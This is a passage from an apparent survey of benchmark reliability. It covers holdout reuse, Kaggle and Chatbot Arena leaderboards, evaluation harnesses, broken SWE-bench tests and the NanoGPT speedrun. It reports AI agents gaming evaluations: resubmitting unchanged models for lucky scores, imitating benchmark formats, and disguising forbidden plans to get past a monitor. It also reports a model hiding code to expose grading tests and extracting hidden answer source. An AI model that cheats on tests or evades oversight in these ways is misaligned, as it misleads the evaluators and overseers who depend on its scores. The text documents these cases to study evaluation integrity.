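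The guarantee is weak for small test sets. For n = 1,000, k = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Blum and Hardt's inequality allows an error of about 0.38 even with the best choice of η, which is too large to rank submissions. Lowering the bound to 0.08, which 1,000 items achieve when submissions are fixed in advance, takes about 100,000 items.

In practice the Ladder did much better than this worst case. Blum and Hardt tried the random-answer attack against a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, using 4,000 labels, and the bias stayed within what chance would produce. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the rerun mainly shows that the Ladder does not disrupt an honest competition. Later work found weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*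 (2016) reports a flaw that lets competitors overfit severely when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows with the number of accounts that one participant controls.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout is for analysts who need an answer to every question, including whether a disappointing result is real. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout data:

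1. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training data and the holdout data.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in their experiment, plus some random noise), the analyst gets back the training value, which was already available.
4. If they differ by more, the analyst gets the holdout value with noise added, and the algorithm takes one unit off a fixed budget B.
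5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout data except when a result fails to hold up. Suppose the analyst asks m questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, with a probability of at most β of any failure. Dwork and colleagues prove that, until the budget B runs out, a holdout on the order of √B · ln(m/β)/τ² items is enough, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The number of questions can thus grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of overfitted results it can detect grows at most about quadratically.

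On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When the researchers linked 20 of the attributes to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The simulations used looser settings than the proof requires.

### Kaggle and ImageNet

Kaggle, the largest platform for machine learning competitions, uses a simpler safeguard. It randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part and releases all the items without labels. Competitors submit predictions for every item without knowing which part it belongs to. The leaderboard shows only the public score during the contest, and the private score determines the winner at the end. Because competitors get no feedback from the private part, the bound for fixed submissions applies to it.

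Comparing the two scores also shows how much competitors overfitted. In a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in simulated particle collisions, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

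*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found that cases like this are rare. It compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points, and the public score was higher about as often as the private score. Five contests had larger gaps. Four of them had very small test sets (one public set held 90 items) or items from very few sources, such as recordings from seven people. In the fifth, the test set was not split randomly into public and private parts. Among the top 10% of submissions to one of the largest contests, public scores were about one point too high. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test items.

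*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance and some large gaps.

ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, had no private part, and researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same test images for years. Benjamin Recht and his co-authors built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas gains due to overfitting should have shrunk. The fall in accuracy may instead come from small differences in how the two teams chose the photographs, although the experiment cannot fully separate this cause from overfitting.

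Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is milder than the theory allows partly because analysts in effect run the Ladder on themselves when they use the test set only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the last one. Kaggle's competitors also knew that the private score would decide the prize, so they had little reason to optimize for the public one. Leaderboards without a private score lack this incentive.

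### Selective submission and contamination

Much of this evidence dates from 2019 or earlier and concerns models whose builders knew what was in the training data. Language models train on huge amounts of text, which may include test questions or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. Companies also have more to gain from a high ranking than most Kaggle competitors did.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023, uses constantly changing questions, which appears to protect it well against contamination. Visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the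 Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if every version is equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, the highest-rated copy would score about 20 points above its true rating on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Reporting only the best score is the selective reporting that preregistration is meant to prevent. The organizer could stop it by publishing every score, which Singh and colleagues recommend along with a limit on private tests.

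They also measured how much access to the Arena's prompts helps a model. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. The model had become better suited to this kind of question without seeing any leaked test answers. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their experiments with identical copies and training data do not depend on anyone's view of the Arena's motives.

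A related problem is that testing a model on its developer's servers gives the developer the questions. The answers can stay secret, but a developer who keeps the questions could have experts solve them before the next model comes out. A test set can therefore become a less reliable test of later models even if its holder never publishes an item.

### Scoring AI systems that do research

A held-out test can also check research by AI systems, since the organizer can score a finished method without following the reasoning that led to it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August. The agents had to find training methods that reduce alignment failures, in which a model acts against what its developers or users intend. The study covered ten such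 failures in small open models with about two to seven billion parameters.

| Alignment failure | Behavior that the training should reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | carrying out a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | taking covert or harmful steps for an unnecessary advantage |
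| Deception | knowingly stating a falsehood under pressure |
| Hallucination | making claims that the supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | letting a person's demographic group shape the content |
| Privacy violation | revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently without knowing |

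Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, write a short paper describing it, and then train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The system locked the paper before any results came back. A separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks and posted the score where all five agents could see it. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores but never saw the test questions.

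For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

It combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. It also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

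The agents used these scores to improve their methods, so the scores could be inflated by adaptive overfitting. Chen and colleagues therefore held out another benchmark for each failure. The agents' instructions never mentioned these benchmarks, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing them. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

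The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it a less independent test. For the final test they used Petri, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. Neither the agents nor the researchers had used Petri to select a method. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length in Petri, and their gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

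#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. Participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

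The comparison favors the agents in two ways. First, the human participants could not see a score and revise their idea, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upward, as it does on the Arena. Second, the comparison used the benchmarks the agents had optimized against. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, and they do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

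They also mention that the study covers only failures that existing tests can measure, that nobody checked whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and that stronger human researchers with more time might have done better. The paper's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the revised title makes a narrower claim. Anthropic both supplied the agents' model and ran the tests, so the benchmarks were hidden from the agents but not held by an independent organization.

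#### Attempts to cheat

A monitoring system flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and in ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. These are small-scale versions of selective submission and contamination, and agents tried them without pressure from a company to improve its ranking. In eight cases, some of which overlap with the others, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The true number could be higher, since the count includes only what the monitor caught.

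AI agents have also attacked an evaluation's scorer instead of doing the task, so keeping a test set secret now requires computer security as well as discretion.

### Who should hold the test set

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, shows why the holder's independence matters. According to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems from Epoch. OpenAI owns these problems and can see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch remains free to test any company's models and publish the results.

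Epoch did not have permission to disclose OpenAI's role until around December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who might have access to their work. In a statement that appears in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch called its inconsistent communication a mistake and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

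Readers could not check a verbal agreement, so the holdout set was the more useful safeguard, but it was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's figure but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on a holdout set still in development. A commenter in *bruce's Shortform* warned that an earlier statement from Epoch could give the impression that the set already existed. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or reported a false score, but for a time nobody without a stake in the result could confirm it.

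A company can pay for a test without being allowed to read it, provided the contract says so from the start and the test's holder discloses who paid. The holder should also be free to publish unwelcome scores and should keep a public count of submissions, because readers need that number to work out the margin of error. Outsiders cannot inspect secret items, so wrong answer keys or broken graders may go unnoticed for longer. Publishing a random sample of the items would let readers judge their quality while the rest stay hidden.

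### What the score leaves open

Even a perfectly guarded test set measures only how well a method performs on cases like those in the set. Testing a method on new tasks, for example, doesn't show whether it will work on a different model. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model with feedback from a weaker one, and they far outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes further tests of their two best methods on tasks the agents had not seen. But when Anthropic tried the winning method on its own production models, the effect vanished, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

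A good score also does not explain why a method works. In the August study, 98% of the agents' methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The better scores could mean that the model relies more on evidence, or that it disagrees with users more in general. In their papers, the agents give reasons for their methods, but a method can score well even if those reasons are wrong. To test an explanation, researchers have to change one part of a method at a time and compare the results. Chen and colleagues did this for their own research system. Removing the literature review lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, but they ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive.

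Some research questions have no known answers to hold back. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks whose results people cannot easily judge, such as assessing whether a new AI system is safe overall. AI agents doing this research could produce a convincing assessment with a serious error that neither they nor people notice. A hidden test set would not expose the error unless someone already knew which cases to put in it.

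## Standardized evaluation harnesses, from ARC-AGI-3 to the NanoGPT speedrun

Two testers can give the same model the same hidden questions and get very different scores, because a score also depends on how the tester runs the model. A language model on its own only produces text. Before it can play a game or repair a program, someone has to write software that sends it the task, carries out the actions it chooses, returns the results and grades the outcome. This software is the evaluation harness, and it fixes:

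- the prompt, including any worked examples or advice
- the tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a place to run code
- the budget of time, money, actions or tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write)
- the number of attempts, and whether the best one or the average counts
- context management, which decides how much of its earlier work the model still sees during a long task
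- the scoring, including the treatment of malformed answers and forbidden shortcuts.

Each of these choices can change a score while the model stays the same. A model that solves a kind of task 40% of the time will score about 40% with one attempt per task. If the tester allows three independent attempts and counts the best, the same model will score 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Two scores are comparable only if the testers made the same choices, and a shared harness fixes those choices for everyone in code that anyone can read.

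EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for testing language models, gives each benchmark a configuration file that specifies the data set, the template that turns an item into a prompt, the number of worked examples to show first, and the scoring rule. The program builds the prompts, sends them to the model, grades the replies and reports the score. The file also has a version number, so a paper can state exactly which rules it used.

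For many multiple-choice tests, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and picks the most probable one, rather than asking the model to write an answer. This favors short options, because each extra word usually lowers the total probability, so the program can also divide the logarithm of the probability by the option's length. Suppose a 5-character option has a log-probability of −4 and a 20-character option has −10. The short option has the higher total, but the long one has the higher value per character, −0.5 compared with −0.8. The choice of rule can therefore change whether the model's answer is marked correct.

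Harnesses have bugs, so a tester should first try one on a model whose score is already known. Before comparing models on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced the result OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). CAIS also fixed several bugs in Harbor, the framework it used, and documented its hardware, which can affect coding scores.

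### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who completed the same levels. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

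The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives the state of the game, chooses an action, and can write notes to carry forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that after every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the working that a model writes before its visible reply. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

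The Provider Adapter harness uses the features that a model's developer built for long tasks. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a compact version instead of deleting them. OpenAI had already tried these two settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

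ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost in $1,000s | Provider Adapter: cost in $1,000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
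| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

At the same level of effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 36 to 81 points and always lowered the cost. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter scores are so close together that "high" effort may have scored best by chance, so 99.9% is best read as "nearly everything".

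Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% can be compared because both models were tested under the same conditions on the Standard harness, where Astra led by about 55 points. The 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. It is weak evidence of Astra's lead over other models unless they have also been tested with their developers' features switched on.

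News coverage nevertheless widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and admits that TNW's own launch story made the same comparison. Both scores were correct, but the conclusion people drew from comparing them was wrong.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness should take priority. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use, because its customers do not use models that lose their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should need only the notes it chooses to keep, and that a common interface is the fairest way to compare companies. Outsiders can also read those notes, but even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. ARC Prize now publishes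 both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two conditions.

Other harnesses can give different results. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with that harness, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The company was testing its own product, and the result is not an ARC Prize score. If the result holds up, a near-perfect score on these games is evidence about the model and its harness together, not just the model.

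A rerun can be expensive even with a shared harness. Repeating one row of ARC Prize's table would cost about $43,000 to $73,000, so most readers will have to trust that ARC Prize ran its published code correctly.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A harness scores every model by the same rule, so a faulty rule leads to the same mistake for every model. This is common in coding benchmarks. SWE-bench takes real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects and has a model write the change. OpenAI explains that the harness then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original programmers' fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the model has also fixed the problem. The second group passed both before and after the fix, and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else.

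The tests take little time to run, and nobody has to read the code. But the original programmers wrote them to check their own solution. A test might require a function name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name would fail. A fix that handles only some of the cases can also pass.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 after working with the benchmark's creators to remove such problems. Eighteen months later it withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so this share does not apply to the whole set. Still, a programmer who solved all 500 correctly could lose about 16 percentage points to bad tests.

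The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. This makes the bad tests more harmful, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix. Scores on the benchmark may therefore reflect memorization more than skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed, AI agents first examined the tasks by running tests and inspecting files, and five experienced engineers then independently reviewed each task the agents flagged. The engineers found more faults than the agents. For example, they judged that 9.4% of tasks had tests that covered too little, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

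The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, models must have passed some of the broken ones, possibly because lax tests accepted incomplete work or because the models copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public records of past code changes.

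These benchmarks rank OpenAI's products, so the company has an interest in how people judge them. But its criticism is easier to check than most, because other people can inspect the tasks and tests.

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, also had errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. An automatic grader can instantly compare a model's answer with the stored one, but if the stored answer is wrong, a correct solution scores zero. Mathematicians have to work through the problem again to find such an error.

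Audits like these are slow, expert work, and they belong under f, the cost of checking fidelity.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even if every test is sound, the tester has to decide what counts as solving a task. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, uses a "time horizon" to summarize a model's performance on software tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

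When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests that would grade its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
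|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

All three figures come from the same runs. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is useful for knowing how often the model does the work as instructed. This may underrate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer key as doing the work. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

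METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, including OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of competing models. It also suspects that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A different harness could therefore change both how often the model cheats and how much the cheating affects the measurement.

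### A research claim as a timed run

The scores so far describe AI models, but a harness can also check a claim about a research method. Suppose a paper claims that a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training) works faster than the usual one. To believe this, the reader has to trust that the author tuned the old optimizer as carefully as the new one, measured both on the same hardware and didn't pick a lucky run. The NanoGPT speedrun, a race between training methods, removes much of the need for this trust.

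The speedrun grew out of a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and his collaborators that trained a small language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 45 minutes. Contestants try to reach the same level in less time on the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target is a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 on about 10.5 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An average of 3.28 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27.

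Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the rules as they stood in February 2025:

1. Contestants may not change the stream of training or validation text.
2. They must supply enough logs to show, at p < 0.01, that the mean loss is no higher than 3.28.
3. They may not add compiler settings that save a few seconds of training at the price of a very long preparation.

Everything else is open to change, including the design of the network.

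The second rule exists because training involves randomness, and the same script ends with a slightly different loss each time. Suppose ten runs have a mean loss of 3.2785 and a standard deviation of 0.0015. A t-test compares the distance from the target with the uncertainty in the mean:

t = (3.28 − 3.2785) / (0.0015/√10) ≈ 3.2.

The one-sided p-value is about 0.006, so the record counts. Four runs with the same mean and spread would give t = 2 and p ≈ 0.07, so the contestant would have to submit more runs or train slightly longer.

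As with any significance test, a contestant who tries enough variants will eventually find one that passes by luck. Fresh runs of the winning script expose lucky passes and take little compute.

In early 2025, a reader with the right machine could repeat a NanoGPT speedrun record by entering five lines of commands, waiting about five minutes for the code to compile, and training the model for three minutes. This used about one GPU-hour, or $3 at an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Even if confirming a 1% improvement takes ten runs, at about $30 in total, finding it costs roughly 80 times as much.

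The speedrun also addresses the problem of badly tuned baselines. In an ordinary paper, the person who tunes the baseline usually hopes to beat it. The speedrun's baseline is the current record, which many people have already tried to make as fast as possible.

### What Muon does, and what its record shows

Keller Jordan, who runs the speedrun, and Jeremy Bernstein introduced the Muon optimizer in October 2024. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. At each training step, an optimizer calculates a matrix of changes for each weight matrix. A few directions tend to dominate these changes, so an ordinary update moves the weights a lot in those directions and very little in the others. Muon makes the changes about equally large in every direction.

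In mathematical terms, any matrix G can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains the singular values, which measure how strongly G acts along each direction. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, in which every singular value is 1. Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow, so Muon scales G down and then applies a short formula five times. Each round changes a singular value s to

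3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

Over five rounds, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71, and one of 0.01 becomes 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and 0.70. The two end up almost equal, although the first started ten times as large. The results end up between about 0.7 and 1.1 instead of at exactly 1, but Jordan found that this makes little difference to training.

Muon's first record cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and an improved version reached 22.3 minutes a week later. According to the project's own description, Muon is about 1.5 times as sample-efficient as Adam, the standard optimizer, and takes less than 2% extra time. At that efficiency, it needs about a third less text to reach the same loss.

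The table of records lists no log for the 24.9-minute run that introduced Muon, although it has one for the improved version. Even when there is a log, it confirms only that a script reached the target in a given time. Record 5, for example, cut the time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2 with four changes at once, and its log does not show how much each contributed.

A successful rerun does not show that the code does what its author thinks. Station, an AI system from Dualverse AI, found that the compiled program had been ignoring the setting for the attention window, which limits how far back in the text the model looks. People had missed the bug for months, and anyone who reran the affected records would still have got the right times.

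### From 45 minutes to seconds

| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention, a faster way to process long text |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | several changes to attention and the optimizers |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 77th record |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | adjustable gate on the attention layers |
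| by October 2026 | 39.9 s | lower-precision arithmetic, a large lookup table and other changes |
| October 2026 | 6.7 s (claimed) | hints from a second lookup table |

In an April review, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Together, the records made training about 31 times faster. Techniques imported from existing papers or software account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and new inventions for 1.6. Simple changes matter a great deal; switching to FlexAttention, a ready-made software feature, cut the time by 30%. Inventions became more common as the easy imports ran out, and made up a third of the records after the first 20.

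Some of the gains come more from engineering than from machine learning. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. Changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and engineering changes, such as faster routines for the chips, saved about 9. An engineering gain may disappear on different hardware.

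The official history also leaves out the failed attempts behind each record. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), one of three Yale students describes going through dozens of failed experiments before finding a change that saved 0.6 seconds.

The organizers have had to change the harness as contestants found gaps in it. Before February 2025, contestants could use a compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds of timed training but took about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. The organizers banned the setting, changed how they timed the warm-up, and re-timed the current record, which rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes with no change to the method. Had they kept the old time, the next contestant would have had to make up almost 4 seconds just to match the record.

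The 6.7-second claim is harder to assess because some validation passages also appear in the text used to build the method's hints. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) uses the machine's mostly idle processors to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Validation passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* occur only a few times in the table's source text, yet hints reduce the loss on them from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19. However, Brunborg says that most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

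If the logs are right, the model and table together reach the target in 6.7 seconds. Whether this is a faster way to train a language model depends on what a reader thinks the speedrun measures, because much of the knowledge that earlier records had to put into the network's weights is now in a table. The organizers can accept the run, exclude it or give it its own category, but they cannot decide this from the log. They faced a similar case in January 2025, when a contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes by tokenizing the text differently. They left that run out of the official history because it changed the token stream, but listed it separately as a notable run.

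### AI agents in the race

The speedrun suits AI agents because they can test an idea in minutes and get a clear result. Testers can also use the record history to evaluate agents. They give an agent the script of one record, with or without a description of the next improvement, and see whether the agent can reproduce the known gain. Agents built on models from early 2025 struggled with this even with detailed hints.

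Agents have since contributed new records. METR counted four by April 2026, each of which also credits a person:

- Hiverge improved the way the eight chips share work and the control of the network's skip connections.
- Locus combined several steps of the loss calculation into one.
- Aster improved how a routine reads memory.
- Station raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter sequences.

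METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate, but no shallower than those behind a typical recent human record. Nobody has published how many attempts the agents made, how much computing they used or how much their human partners guided them. In June, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Brunborg's list of records goes from 79.2 to 76.26 seconds, with no entry at 77.34, but later retiming could explain the difference.

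Prime Intellect, which provides computing for AI research, has published fuller accounts of agents working on a separate optimizer track. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial weights and some other settings, and they are scored on the number of training steps instead of the time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work in May by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The best run, by Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

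A later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 153 runs by 18 models. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days and closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Opus 5 came second at 2,920 steps, closing 53.6% of the gap. These percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. People had therefore moved well ahead of the agents' May result, perhaps with help from AI.

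A few fresh runs of the best script are enough to confirm its score, so nobody needs to read all 10,000 experiments from May. But rerunning the script does not show whether it would work on anything except this small model.

### Does Muon work on larger models?

Critics of the speedrun often say that its winning techniques may suit only one small network and one dataset. Jordan accepts that this is hard to refute and expects that some of the techniques will not scale. In October 2024, he applied that month's version of the speedrun to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, for $233 instead of the $576 that Karpathy's version had cost. This shows that the combined techniques worked on a larger model, but it doesn't isolate Muon's contribution.

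Stronger evidence for Muon comes from the companies that adopted it. METR notes that the developers of two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, used it. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW, the common version of Adam. A company paying for a large training run has good reason to choose its optimizer carefully, but it may have less reason to publish a comparison that makes its choice look unnecessary.

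Kaiyue Wen and his co-authors at Stanford found a smaller advantage in an independent comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They tested ten optimizers on models of four sizes, tuning each optimizer carefully. Optimizers that treat the weights as matrices, as Muon does, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, close to the speedrun's size, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They also found that poorly tuned baselines had inflated many earlier claims about new optimizers, which may explain part of the disagreement with Moonshot's figure.

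These results do not contradict the speedrun's logs, which cover only a model with 124 million parameters. Muon may also still be worth using. A 1.1-fold speed-up reduces computation by about 9%, which would save about $4.5 million on a $50 million training run. But the Stanford experiments do not show whether the advantage levels off beyond 1.2 billion parameters or keeps shrinking. Finding out would require training much larger models with both optimizers and tuning each one properly, and rerunning that experiment would cost far more than $3.

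## Executable papers and the SCORE reproducibility project

Most research has no shared harness like the speedrun's, so authors who want others to rerun an analysis have to supply everything it needs. A paper that comes with all of this is an executable paper. Besides the text, it contains:

- the data
- the code, ideally covering every step from cleaning the raw data to drawing the figures
- the environment, meaning the programming language and software packages with their version numbers, often as a container from which a computer can rebuild the same set-up
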